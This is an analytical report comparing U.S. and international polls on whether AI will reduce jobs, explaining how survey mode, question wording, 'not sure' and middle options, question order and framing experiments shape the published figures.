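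The figures outside the U.S. come from Pew's spring 2026 global survey, which interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries between February 8 and May 13 (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*). The survey covered Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem, among others, but not China. The average sample was about 1,170 people per country, so each national figure has a margin of error of 3 points or a little more. The American figure is almost certainly from June 2026, because Pew's topline shows no other reading that year. If so, Americans answered at least five weeks after everyone else.

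These countries are harder to compare because Pew did not interview people the same way everywhere. The spring survey used a mix of telephone, in-person and online interviews, according to Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*. For countries outside the U.S., the modes below are the ones Pew used a year earlier for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). Pew generally keeps the same mode in a country from one year to the next.

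| Country | Expect fewer jobs | Usual mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | 76% | Panel, mostly online |
| South Korea | 76% | Telephone |
| United States | 71% | Panel, mostly online |
| Hungary | About half | In person |
| Nigeria | Evenly split | In person |

Pew interviews people at home in countries where a sample of phone numbers or internet users would miss too much of the population. Those countries tend to be poorer, so comparing rich countries with middle-income ones also means comparing people who answered on a screen or by phone with people who answered face to face. People often give a live interviewer a more optimistic answer than they would give on a screen, which could make Nigerians look more hopeful relative to Australians than they are. The order of the answer choices also affects people differently depending on how they take the survey.

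These effects are probably too small to explain the whole pattern. South Koreans answered by phone and were as pessimistic as Australians, who mostly answered online. A difference of 20 points or more between countries is much larger than survey mode usually produces on a question that isn't embarrassing to answer. Mode and chance together could account for most of a smaller difference, such as the 5 points between the U.S. and South Korea.

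In several middle-income countries, a large share of people were not sure what AI would do to jobs. Pew interviews people in person in most of these countries, which suggests that many of them really had no view. Online surveys might be expected to have the most unsure people, because respondents see "not sure" on the screen and can choose it without admitting it to an interviewer. People who have heard little about AI have little to base a forecast on.

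These "not sure" answers also lower the share expecting fewer jobs. If four in five people with a view expect job losses in each of two countries, but 10% of adults are unsure in the first and 40% in the second, the published shares will be 72% and 48%. A ranking of countries by pessimism should therefore also consider the share expecting more jobs and the ratio between the two shares.

When Gallup International asked people in 61 countries about their own jobs, worry was highest in poorer economies, led by the Philippines, and lowest in places such as Estonia and Sweden, according to The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*. Gallup International's question differed from Pew's, but if both results hold, the gap between what people expect for their country and what they fear for themselves is widest in the richest countries, where workers who lose a job usually have more to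 fall back on.

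## Other polls on AI and jobs, and why their numbers differ

When other pollsters asked Americans about AI and jobs in general in 2026, 58% to 79% gave the pessimistic answer, so Pew's 71% is near the middle. The range is much wider for questions about people's own jobs. In one survey 6% of workers thought AI would replace their job, and in another 59% of young adults saw AI as a threat to their job prospects.

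The highest national figure comes from Gallup's yearly business survey with Bentley University. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next 10 years, and 6% expect an increase, according to Semafor. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a telephone poll, reports that 70% expect fewer job opportunities. CBS News (2026) and YouGov, in a poll for The Economist (2026), asked almost the same question and got 65% and 63%. For *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026), Verasight asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether AI's impact on employment would be positive or negative, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a figure of 58%.

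The research company Ipsos ran three more of the polls. Two were for the Reuters news agency, and their results appear in Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) and Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). The third, Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), was for a progressive economic policy group. The Harvard Institute of Politics' *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025) and Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), which the polling firm Generation Lab conducted, covered only young people.

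| Poll and dates | Who answered | Question, shortened | Whose jobs | Time horizon | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup and Bentley, 2026 | U.S. adults | AI's effect on the number of U.S. jobs | Country | 10 years | 79% reduce, 6% increase |
| Quinnipiac University, March 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 adults | Will AI decrease or increase "job opportunities for people"? | People in general | None | 70% decrease, 7% increase, 18% not much difference, 5% no opinion |
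| Verasight, May 13–18, 2026 | 1,000 adults | Agree or disagree: AI "will cause widespread job losses" | American workers | 10 years | 68% agree |
| CBS News, May 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | Will AI increase, decrease or not affect the number of U.S. jobs? | Country | None | 65% decrease, 18% increase, 17% no effect |
| YouGov, February 13–16, 2026 | U.S. adults | AI's effect on the number of U.S. jobs | Country | None | 63% decrease, 7% increase, 12% no effect |
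| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 adults | AI's impact on "employment and jobs" | Not specified | 10 years | 58% negative, 12% positive, 23% equal, 7% not sure |
| Ipsos for Reuters, August 13–18, 2025 | 4,446 adults | Concern about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently" | People in general | None | 71% concerned, 28% not |
| Ipsos for Groundwork, June 11–16, 2026 | 1,533 workers and job seekers aged 18–75 | Will AI improve the "worker experience" or worsen it, partly "by eliminating jobs"? | U.S. workers | None | 67% worsen, 30% improve |
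| Reuters/Ipsos, June 3–8, 2026 | 4,531 adults | Worry that AI could put you or someone in your household out of work | Household | None | 53% worried, 37% not, 10% unsure or no answer |
| Harvard Institute of Politics, November 3–7, 2025 | 2,040 people aged 18–29 | How much of a threat is AI "to your job prospects"? | Own | None | 26% major, 33% minor, 23% none, 16% don't know |
| Same poll | Same people | Will AI create more opportunities for you or take more away? | Own | None | 44% take away, 14% create, 17% no change, 23% don't know |
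| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 17–March 20, 2026 | 1,330 adults | Worry that you could lose your job or some of your hours to AI | Own | None | 29% worried, 41% not, 30% not working |
| Quinnipiac University, March 19–23, 2026 | 800 employed adults | Concern that AI "may make your job obsolete" | Own | None | 30% concerned, 69% not |
| Ipsos for Groundwork, June 11–16, 2026 | 1,309 employed people | Which view of AI's effect on your job comes closest to yours? | Own | None | 6% replace it, 34% improve it, 24% worsen it, 34% no effect |
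| Axios, July 29–August 4, 2026 | 1,075 people aged 18–34 | Have you or someone you know lost a job to AI? | Own and acquaintances' | Past | 27% yes |

### Worry and expectation

In August 2025, 71% of adults told Ipsos they were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. According to HRD's *AI sparks job loss concerns in US, poll shows*, 28% were not concerned. A smaller share, 56%, had told Quinnipiac in April 2025 that AI was likely to mean fewer job opportunities (trend figures in Quinnipiac University, 2026).

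People can worry about something they don't expect to happen, such as a house fire. Someone who thought there was a one-in-four chance of mass unemployment could reasonably tell Ipsos they were concerned and tell Quinnipiac that AI wouldn't make much difference. The answer choices would have widened the gap, because nearly all of Ipsos's respondents took a side, while 31% of Quinnipiac's expected little difference or gave no opinion. But Ipsos described a harsher outcome, permanent unemployment for too many people, which probably lowered its figure.

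The 71% in the August 2025 poll matches Pew's figure for June 2026, but the two don't confirm each other, because the first poll measured worry and Pew measured expectations ten months later.

Reuters reported that 53% of adults in June 2026 feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, while 30% of workers told Quinnipiac in March that they were concerned about their own job. A household question covers more jobs. If two people in a couple each had a 30% chance of worrying about their own job, independently of each other, there would be a 51% chance that at least one of them did. But many households have one worker or none, and couples often share their worries, so the extra jobs can't explain the whole gap. Retired people could also say yes on behalf of a working son or daughter at home, and a spouse may worry more about a job than the person who does it.

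### The country's jobs and one's own

Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll has the clearest contrast between national and personal expectations outside Pew's work, because the same interviewers asked the same people about both. About 70% of adults expected fewer job opportunities, while 30% of workers were concerned about their own job. The gap remains among workers alone, since 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers also expected fewer opportunities. Quinnipiac asked what people *expected* for the country but how *concerned* they were for themselves. People tend to report concern more often than expectation, so a personal question about expectations might have produced an even bigger gap.

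Blue-collar workers were about as pessimistic as white-collar workers about the country but less worried for themselves. Only 22% were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, compared with 32% of white-collar workers, and 60% weren't concerned at all. The 10-point difference is barely larger than the margin of error, which is about 9 points for a difference between groups of this size. But it makes sense, because 49% of white-collar workers used AI in their job, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers. Blue-collar workers can believe that AI threatens office jobs without seeing a threat to their own.

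Polls that ask about a person's own job can also differ a good deal from each other. Annenberg's 29% is close to Quinnipiac's 30%, and the two polls were only days apart, but Annenberg's base included the 30% of adults who weren't working. Among workers alone, 41% were worried, 11 points more than in Quinnipiac's poll. Quinnipiac asked about a job becoming obsolete, while Annenberg asked about losing a job or having hours reduced, which can happen long before an employer stops needing that kind of work.

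### Losing a job and seeing it change

In a poll about three months after Quinnipiac's, Ipsos found that only 6% of workers thought AI would replace their job. The two results don't contradict each other, because the polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that AI "may" make their job obsolete. Ipsos asked workers which of five descriptions of AI's effect came closest to their view, so a worker who saw a 20% chance of being replaced would sensibly have chosen a different description.

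Another 34% said AI was unlikely to replace their job but would improve it. A further 12% thought AI would make some of their tasks harder, and 12% thought it would make the job less fulfilling. Together, the 24% who expected their job to get worse were about four times the share who expected to lose it. These workers might well tell another pollster that AI was a threat to their work.

In the same survey, 67% of respondents chose the statement that AI in U.S. workplaces will make the worker experience worse "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers." The other choice was that AI will free up time from repetitive tasks and help with harder ones, and neither statement let respondents say that little would change. A nurse who expected no job losses but a faster pace of work would probably have picked the negative statement, so the 67% can't be read as the share who expect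 fewer jobs.

Ipsos also asked people about AI's impact on their own line of work, and 36% saw a positive impact, 28% a negative one and 34% none. Respondents were pessimistic about workers in general but slightly optimistic about their own field.

### "Not sure" and the middle answers

YouGov and CBS News asked about AI's effect on the number of U.S. jobs in almost the same words, three months apart, and found almost the same share expecting a decrease. Their other results differ a lot. In YouGov's poll, 7% expected an increase, and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 12% expected no effect. The remaining 18% chose none of the three answers, presumably because they weren't sure. But the three answers that CBS published add up to 100%.

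If YouGov's unsure respondents had split the way everyone else did, the share expecting a decrease would have risen from 63% to 77%. CBS's figure for a decrease is 65%, only 2 points above YouGov's, while its figure for no effect is 5 points higher and its figure for an increase is 11 points higher. People without a firm opinion may guess more hopefully than people who have one. CBS also named "increase" first in its question, which could have drawn in some of the undecided. The share expecting an increase was more than twice as large in the CBS poll, a difference that the 63% and 65% figures don't show.

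Offering a middle answer can reduce the share of people who choose a pessimistic one. Annenberg and Gallup both asked about the next 10 years, but 58% expected a negative impact in Annenberg's poll, while 79% expected fewer jobs in Gallup's. Annenberg let people choose "equal," and 23% did. That answer suits someone who expects AI to create as many jobs as it destroys. Annenberg also asked about "impact," which is vaguer than the number of jobs.

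Comparing only the people who took a side removes some of these differences. Among them, 93% expected fewer jobs in both the Gallup and Pew Research Center polls, 91% in Quinnipiac's and 90% in YouGov's, although the four published figures span 16 points. The share was 78% in the CBS poll, and 83% of Annenberg's respondents who took a side expected a negative impact. The agreement among the first four is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the share stays high whenever hardly anyone expects more jobs. It still suggests that those four polls differ mostly in how many people ended up in the middle or gave no view.

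Agree/disagree questions usually push figures up, because some people agree with almost any statement. Verasight used this format, and 68% agreed that AI would cause widespread job losses within 10 years. CBS offered balanced choices in the same week and got 65%. But Verasight's statement also differed in substance. "Widespread" should put some people off agreeing, while "job losses" is in one way easier to accept than fewer jobs, since millions of people could lose jobs while others were created. The effects of format and wording may have nearly cancelled out, so the similar results don't show that the format made little difference.

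### Young adults

In the Harvard poll, 59% of 18- to 29-year-olds saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, but only 44% expected it to take away more opportunities from them than it created. The same people answered both questions in the same sitting, so differences in sample, date or survey mode can't explain the 15-point gap.

Much of the gap between the 59% who saw a threat and the 44% who expected to lose opportunities arises because the 59% includes people who called AI a minor threat. Only 26% called it a major threat, and 33% called it a minor one. A student who thinks AI might take away a few entry-level openings could call that a minor threat and still expect no overall change, or even a gain. The opportunities question asked about the overall effect, and 17% said there would be no change and 23% didn't know. Only 16% didn't know on the threat question. Even if all of the 44% also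 saw a threat, at least 15% of respondents saw one without expecting to lose opportunities overall.

The Harvard team also asked about threats from outsourcing (48%) and immigration (31%) in the same list, in random order. This could have led some people to rate AI relative to the other two. The opportunities question came before any mention of a threat.

The gap between the parties also depends on the question. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), 52% of young Democrats and 37% of young Republicans expected AI to take away opportunities, a 15-point gap. When asked whether AI was a threat, 66% and 59% said it was, a 7-point gap. Young women were more likely than young men to expect lost opportunities (48% and 40%), and college graduates were a little more likely than people without a degree who weren't in college (49% and 42%). Graduates were also more likely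 to expect AI to create opportunities for them (18% and 11%), so they seem to have more definite expectations of AI, both good and bad.

Young adults are pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs nationally in every poll, but the polls differ on whether they are more pessimistic than other age groups. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 81% of Gen Z adults (those born in 1997 or later) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 70% of all adults. Annenberg found that 69% of adults under 30 expected a negative impact, compared with 58% overall. In Gallup's poll, adults under 30 were slightly less pessimistic than the public as a whole (75% and 79%), and in Pew's they were about level. Annenberg interviewed 213 people under 30, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points, so small differences between polls in how age groups rank mean little. The 11-point gaps in the Quinnipiac and Annenberg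 polls are harder to attribute to sampling error, as is the lack of a similar gap in Gallup's.

When pollsters ask workers about their current jobs, the youngest are not the most concerned. In Quinnipiac's poll, 26% of employed Gen Z adults were concerned about their jobs, compared with 34% of Millennials, who were born between 1981 and 1996. Annenberg's figures, recalculated to exclude people who aren't working, are 33% for adults under 30 and 48% for those aged 30 to 49.

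Harvard's figures may be higher partly because it asked about "job prospects" and "opportunities." About four in ten of its respondents were enrolled in school or taking a course, and many people in their early twenties don't expect to stay in their current job. Someone stocking shelves while finishing an accounting degree could worry a lot about AI's effect on accounting jobs but little about its effect on their current one.

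Axios asked young people about past job losses. AInauten's *Youth poll*, which republished the story, reports that 27% of 18- to 34-year-olds believed they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. The share who lost a job themselves could be much smaller. If 1.5% of people had lost a job this way, and everyone knew 20 others well enough to hear about it, about 27% would have lost one or know someone who had, assuming the losses were scattered at random. Some respondents would also be wrong about the cause, since laid-off workers rarely know exactly why their employer cut the job. Axios notes that research suggests a smaller share of losses from AI.

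### Do the trends agree with Pew's?

Quinnipiac and Gallup have both repeated their questions about jobs in general and, like Pew, found rising pessimism. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share expecting more fell from 13% to 7%. In Gallup's polls, the pessimistic share slipped from 75% to 73% in 2025, then rose to 79% in 2026.

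These polls help to date the 7-point rise that Pew found between August 2024 and June 2026. Gallup found no increase up to 2025, and Quinnipiac found a steep one after April 2025. If the views of Pew's panelists changed at the same time, most of the rise came in the second half of the period between Pew's two surveys.

The polls agree less on how much opinion changed. Quinnipiac found a 14-point increase in 11 months, twice the change Pew found, in half the time. Quinnipiac's 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the 2025 margin was similar, the margin for the change is about 4.7 points, so chance could explain part of the difference from Pew but not the increase. Quinnipiac's starting figure, 56% in April 2025, was also 8 points below what Pew had found the previous summer. That gap is hard to reconcile with Gallup's steady readings unless Quinnipiac's wording or telephone interviews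 lowered its first figure.

Workers' concern about their own jobs has risen as well. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of workers concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. Over the last 11 months of that period, national expectations rose 14 points and personal concern rose 9. This fits the news-coverage explanation, but the 5-point difference is within its margin of error. Relative to its starting level, personal concern rose more.

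Gallup and Pew agree closely on adults under 30. The share expecting fewer jobs rose 13 points in a year in Gallup's polling, from 62% to 75%, and 12 points in two years in Pew's. Gallup also found that the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%, and that 47% thought AI does more harm than good in 2026, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. Pew's concern question, asked in a separate survey with different wording, shows the same shift, so the rise in pessimism among young adults is probably real.

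Gallup's results are hard to reconcile with Pew's for people in late middle age. Pew found concern falling among those aged 50 to 64 for three waves in a row. Gallup reports that negative perceptions of AI grew in every age group between 2025 and 2026, and that the share of 45- to 59-year-olds expecting fewer jobs rose from 75% to 84%. The age bands overlap only partly, and Gallup's "more harm than good" isn't the same as Pew's "more concerned than excited," but Gallup's figures are a reason to be cautious about the decline in concern that Pew found.

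Trends in general attitudes toward AI differ between the polls. Pew's "more concerned" share has barely moved since 2023. In Gallup's polls, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. Reuters reported that 73% were worried about increased AI use in 2026, compared with 68% in 2023. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

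Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose between good and harm or give no opinion, whereas Pew's could choose "equally concerned and excited." If people in that middle group became more pessimistic but still chose that option, Quinnipiac's figure would change and Pew's wouldn't. In March 2026, Quinnipiac also asked about concern and excitement separately. It found that 80% were at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both.

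### Why these gaps can't isolate wording

The gap between two pollsters' figures is not a reliable measure of the effect of wording, because part of any gap between a 2025 poll and a 2026 one may come from the passage of time. Quinnipiac's figure changed by 14 points in 11 months with the same question, as much as most of the gaps between different pollsters.

The pollsters also reach people in different ways. Ipsos recruits its panel from a random sample of addresses, as Pew does, and Annenberg's panel is also based on random selection. Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly dialed numbers. YouGov relies on people who have signed up to take surveys, and Verasight mixes random recruitment with targeted online recruitment. Verasight's list of weighting targets doesn't include party or past vote, though answers to these questions differ by party. In Quinnipiac's poll, 78% of Democrats and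 61% of Republicans expected fewer job opportunities. But with that gap, a sample with 5 points too many Democrats and 5 too few Republicans would be off by less than 1 point overall.

How a survey is conducted also affects its results. Quinnipiac's interviewers don't read out a "not sure" answer, and only 5% of respondents volunteered that they had no opinion. In Pew's mostly online survey, 14% chose "not sure."

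Before the jobs question, Quinnipiac's interviewers also told respondents that AI lets computers do "tasks that humans typically do" and asked them 13 questions about AI, three of them on whether it would do more harm than good. Pew gave its panelists no definition in June 2026. Any explanation of why Quinnipiac got 70% and Pew 71% would have to consider that several effects of this kind were pushing in opposite directions.

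The gap between 59% and 44% in the Harvard poll is stronger evidence about wording than a comparison of Gallup with Annenberg, because both Harvard questions went to the same people, on the same dates and in the same mode. But the two questions differ in topic, answer choices and position in the questionnaire, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

Testing different wordings on random halves of the sample would settle this, and Harvard did so in the same poll, though not for AI. In one half, 19% said they identified as a "capitalist," while in the other, 39% said they supported "capitalism."

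## Experiments that change the wording

Pollsters can measure the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups in the same survey. In a January 2003 Pew Research Center survey, 68% of people favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties," 43% did.

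Pollsters randomly assign each respondent one version of the question, so the groups should be alike in age, politics, use of AI and every other trait, measured or not. The groups also answer in the same week and by the same survey mode. Only the wording differs systematically, so a gap too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

If two groups have n₁ and n₂ people and about half of each choose an answer, the margin of error for the gap between them is 1.96 × √(0.25/n₁ + 0.25/n₂). Splitting Pew's June 2026 wave into halves of 1,744 would give a margin of 3.3 points, small enough to detect most wording effects that matter. For adults under 30, with perhaps 350 people in each half, the margin would be about 7 points. A wording effect as large as that group's 8-point rise in concern that year would be barely detectable, so Pew would need extra young respondents to look for anything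 smaller.

These experiments show how much the answers to two versions of a question differ, but not which version is better. The two Iraq questions were about different things, a war and a war with heavy losses. In other cases, the versions describe the same thing in different words, and neither result is the true level of support. In 2005, 51% of people told Pew they favored letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives," while 44% favored letting doctors assist them "in committing suicide."

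### Agreeing with statements

People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran the best-known experiments on this in the 1970s and published them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one, 60% of a random group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. In another group, 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame. If everyone had answered on content alone, the two figures would have added up to about 100%, not 117%. When a third group had to choose between the two views, 46% blamed individuals.

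According to Pew Research Center, less educated and less informed people are more likely to agree in this way, and the tendency is stronger when an interviewer is present.

Verasight's agree/disagree statement predicted job losses, but other surveys have used an optimistic one. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whether they agreed that automation and AI will create more jobs than they eliminate (*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, 2019). Because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, this wording makes the public look more hopeful. Comparing the two surveys would therefore show a rise in pessimism even if nobody had changed their mind.

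### The answers on offer

When a survey question lists possible answers, people mostly choose from the list. After the 2008 election, Pew Research Center asked which issue had mattered most to voters. When the economy was on a list of five issues, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when they had to answer in their own words. Of the people given the list, 8% gave an answer that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those who answered in their own words.

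In 2021, Pew asked Americans who were concerned about AI to give their reasons in their own words, and 19% named job loss. A list of reasons that included job loss would almost certainly have produced a higher figure.

Offering a "no opinion" answer has a similar effect. In 1974, Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether Russian leaders were basically trying to get along with America. When the interviewer didn't mention "no opinion", 15% said they didn't know, but 38% chose it when the interviewer offered it. Offering it also lowered the share who agreed from 50% to 39%. Among people who gave an opinion, however, the share who agreed hardly changed, at 59% without the option and 63% with it.

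They found the same pattern with middle answers. When they asked whether divorce should be easier or more difficult to obtain, 22% volunteered that it should stay as it was. When "stay the same" was a choice, 40% picked it, and the share who wanted divorce to be more difficult fell from 45% to 33%. In both versions, about six in ten of those who wanted a change wanted divorce to be more difficult.

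These results support comparing AI polls by the balance among people who took a side, at least when the polls differ mainly in the answers they offered. The shares expecting little change in the CBS News and Pew polls would probably have been closer if both had published a "not sure" figure.

Pew's concern question is a likely exception to this rule, though. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, so 85% of those who took a side were more concerned. If Pew dropped "equally concerned and excited," the 37% who chose it might not split that way, because many of them chose it to say they have both feelings. Nobody has published an experiment that removes this answer.

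### Earlier questions and the order of answers

In December 2008, 78% of people told Pew Research Center they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when that question came first. The figure was 88% when Pew first asked how George W. Bush was handling his job. Thinking about an unpopular president made people gloomier about the country. The order made little difference to the answers about Bush.

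In this case, the specific question affected answers to the general one, but not the reverse. If AI questions work the same way, asking about job losses first could easily change how concerned people say they are, because they can base a general feeling on whatever they have just been thinking about. Asking about concern first is less likely to change what they expect to happen to employment.

Earlier questions can also make answers more alike. In November 2008, Pew asked whether Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama or stand up to him. Some 66% said they should work with him, but the share rose to 81% when people were first asked a similar question about whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans. People who had asked one side to cooperate seem to have felt they should ask the same of the other.

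The size of an order effect can change over time. Pew had also run the Bush experiment in December 2004, when Bush was more popular, and found a gap of 6 points (57% and 51%) instead of 10. So even if Pew measured today how a preamble or an earlier question affects answers to its AI questions, it couldn't simply subtract that effect from its 2022 results.

The order of the answers usually matters less. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick studied 118 races in Ohio's 1992 elections, where the order of names on the ballot varied by precinct. The order made a detectable difference in about half the races, nearly always favoring the candidate listed first, by 2.5 points on average. Reading a ballot is much like filling in an online survey.

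Each wave that includes the jobs question contains a small experiment on answer order. The questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2026) includes instructions to rotate "more jobs" and "fewer jobs" and to record which order each person saw. Anyone with the raw data could compare people who saw "fewer jobs" first with people who saw it second. The published percentages combine the two groups. Answer order can't explain a change between the two waves, because Pew rotated the answers in the same way both times.

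### Changing the name of the technology

Researchers have run few wording experiments on AI, and most vary either the name of the technology or a text that people read before the questions.

Zhang and Dafoe asked people whether they agreed that a technology needs careful management, and randomly called it "AI," "robots" or "AI and robots." On a scale from −2 (total disagreement) to 2 (total agreement), the averages in their appendix come to 1.49 for AI, 1.46 for AI and robots and 1.40 for robots. Gaps at least this large would appear about 15% of the time even if the name made no difference. About one person in ten said they didn't know, and the name made no clear difference to that share either.

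But the statement was easy to agree with, since hardly anyone opposes careful management. Across the three versions, 82% agreed and only 6% disagreed, so the name had little room to change the result. A question that divides people more evenly, such as whether they feel excited or concerned, would be a better test of the name's effect.

In the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe showed people ten applications and asked which ones used "AI," "automation," "machine learning" or "robotics," again choosing the term at random. They then compared the share of people who selected each application under each term. Because running ten tests makes a false positive more likely, they counted a difference only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. Nine of the ten applications met this standard, with the biggest difference for industrial robots, followed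 by Google Search. The term made no clear difference for the tenth, social robots that interact with people.

People had different things in mind depending on the word, yet gave the same answer about careful management. A robot arm and a search engine can both need careful management, but they threaten different jobs. The name could therefore matter more in a question about employment, where someone who pictures a robot arm will think about factory workers and someone who pictures a chatbot may think about call centers.

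Zhang and Dafoe also found that some people asked about "robotics" didn't select any of the items with "robots" in their names. People who hurried through the survey were more likely to do this. Someone who skims a question can't react to a change in its wording, so an effect averaged over everyone understates how much the wording affects careful readers. The average is still the right figure for judging a poll, because polls include hurried people too.

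These results date from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The finding that the name doesn't matter may no longer hold now that many people first think of a chatbot when they hear "AI."

### Changing what people read first

Defining AI before asking a question could change the answers by changing what people think AI is. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a test of five definitions by the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues. The institute recruited 250 paid participants through the website Prolific. They rated nine statements about AI, such as that it can think and reason like a human, then read one randomly chosen definition and rated the statements again.

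All five definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns or connections in large amounts of data, and one added that it lacks human awareness or consciousness. Afterward, 21% of people said their understanding of AI had changed, and answers to the nine statements became more accurate on average. FrameWorks found that the plainest definition and the one that mentioned consciousness worked best. They made people less likely to think of AI as sentient.

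Everyone in the test read a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. Only about 50 people read each definition, too few to rank such similar texts with much confidence. FrameWorks published the test in May 2026 but ran it as a pilot before a series of larger experiments that began in July 2022, so participants had probably never used ChatGPT. The first of those larger experiments, with 1,557 adults, compared people who read a definition with people who read nothing. That design would show the effect of Pew's old preamble, but the experiment asked about bias and regulation, not about jobs or general concern.

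Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms affects how people see it. Between January and May 2026 they recruited 900 people in the U.S. through Prolific and kept the 815 who did well enough on a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about either language models (the technology behind chatbots) or systems that recommend films and products. The articles came in two versions. Both said that nobody fully understands the models, but one referred to how they "think" and the other to "the mechanisms behind them."

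Several questions were about replacing workers. People were asked whether AI would be as good as or better than human doctors in 10 to 20 years, and whether they would prefer an AI to a human doctor. They were asked the same about teachers and, more generally, whether AI would replace human experts and human interaction.

Human-like language made little or no difference to these answers. Hou and colleagues tested this with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the data favored "no meaningful effect" for every measure except whether AI would match teachers, where the evidence was inconclusive.

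A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, and they became less confident that testing could make AI safe. But on the combined measure of replacing workers, the data were seven times more likely if the articles had changed nothing than if they had changed something. This comparison is weaker because it uses the same people's answers before and after reading, rather than comparing them with a randomly chosen group who read something else. The articles also weren't about employment. Still, the result suggests that a text can change how people feel about AI in general without changing what they expect it to do to work.

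### A political speech about AI and jobs

The largest of these experiments used a text about jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the U.S., Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They preregistered the study, publicly filing their plan so that they couldn't choose their tests after seeing the results. One randomly chosen group read nothing. The other three each read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician about automation and AI. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs. In the pessimistic version, he or she warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions. The third version combined the two. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing.

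Next, the researchers asked people whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and had them write two arguments for their view. Compared with the group that read nothing, people who read the pessimistic statement were 12.1 percentage points more likely to mention job losses. The mixed statement raised this by 5.5 points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.9. The pessimistic statement also raised support for intervention by 6.7 points, from 64%.

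Some of the 12 points may come from people repeating what they had read, since they had been quizzed on the text moments earlier and job losses were an obvious thing to write about. At the end of the survey, Battiston and colleagues also asked people how likely they thought they were to lose their own job to automation or AI within five years. None of the statements significantly changed the answers. About two months later, they interviewed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on support for intervention or for particular policies.

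The pessimistic and mixed statements mainly affected people who had been optimistic. It makes sense that a text about job losses does little to change the views of people who already expect them. If the same is true of Pew's panel, a preamble suggesting that AI replaces workers would change answers to the jobs question less now, when 71% already expect fewer jobs, than if the public were more evenly divided.

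### Questions about AI and jobs

None of these experiments shows how changing a question about AI and jobs would affect the answers. Battiston and colleagues asked whether AI would increase or decrease the number of jobs over the next five years, but they asked everyone the same question, before anyone read a statement. In the group that read no statement, 66% expected a decrease and 24% an increase.

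Respondents to the same survey also gave short written answers to an open question about how automation and AI were affecting the number of jobs, their quality and wages. An AI model classed 37% of the answers as pessimistic, 23% as balanced and 11% as optimistic. The other 30% came from people who didn't know or whose answers it couldn't classify. So more than a quarter of respondents must have predicted a decrease in jobs and then written something that the model did not class as pessimistic.

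This wasn't a wording experiment, because people answered both questions and the open one also covered pay and quality. Some people may also have expected fewer but better jobs. But the difference is about what we would expect from Schuman and Presser's results, because people with no firm view will make a prediction when a question requires one.

Zhang and Dafoe's experiment seems to be the only published one that varies the wording of a question about AI and jobs. It varied only the time horizon and found no clear effect. No one appears to have randomly compared "fewer jobs" with "fewer job opportunities," a question that offers "not sure" with one that doesn't, or "AI" with "chatbots."

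In January 2019, Pew Research Center ran a wording experiment on a jobs question unrelated to AI. It asked a random half of respondents about the availability of jobs in their area and the other half about the availability of "good jobs." People were more likely to say that plenty of jobs were available when the question left out "good." A similar test on AI could show whether people who expect fewer jobs mean fewer jobs of any kind or fewer jobs they would want to do.

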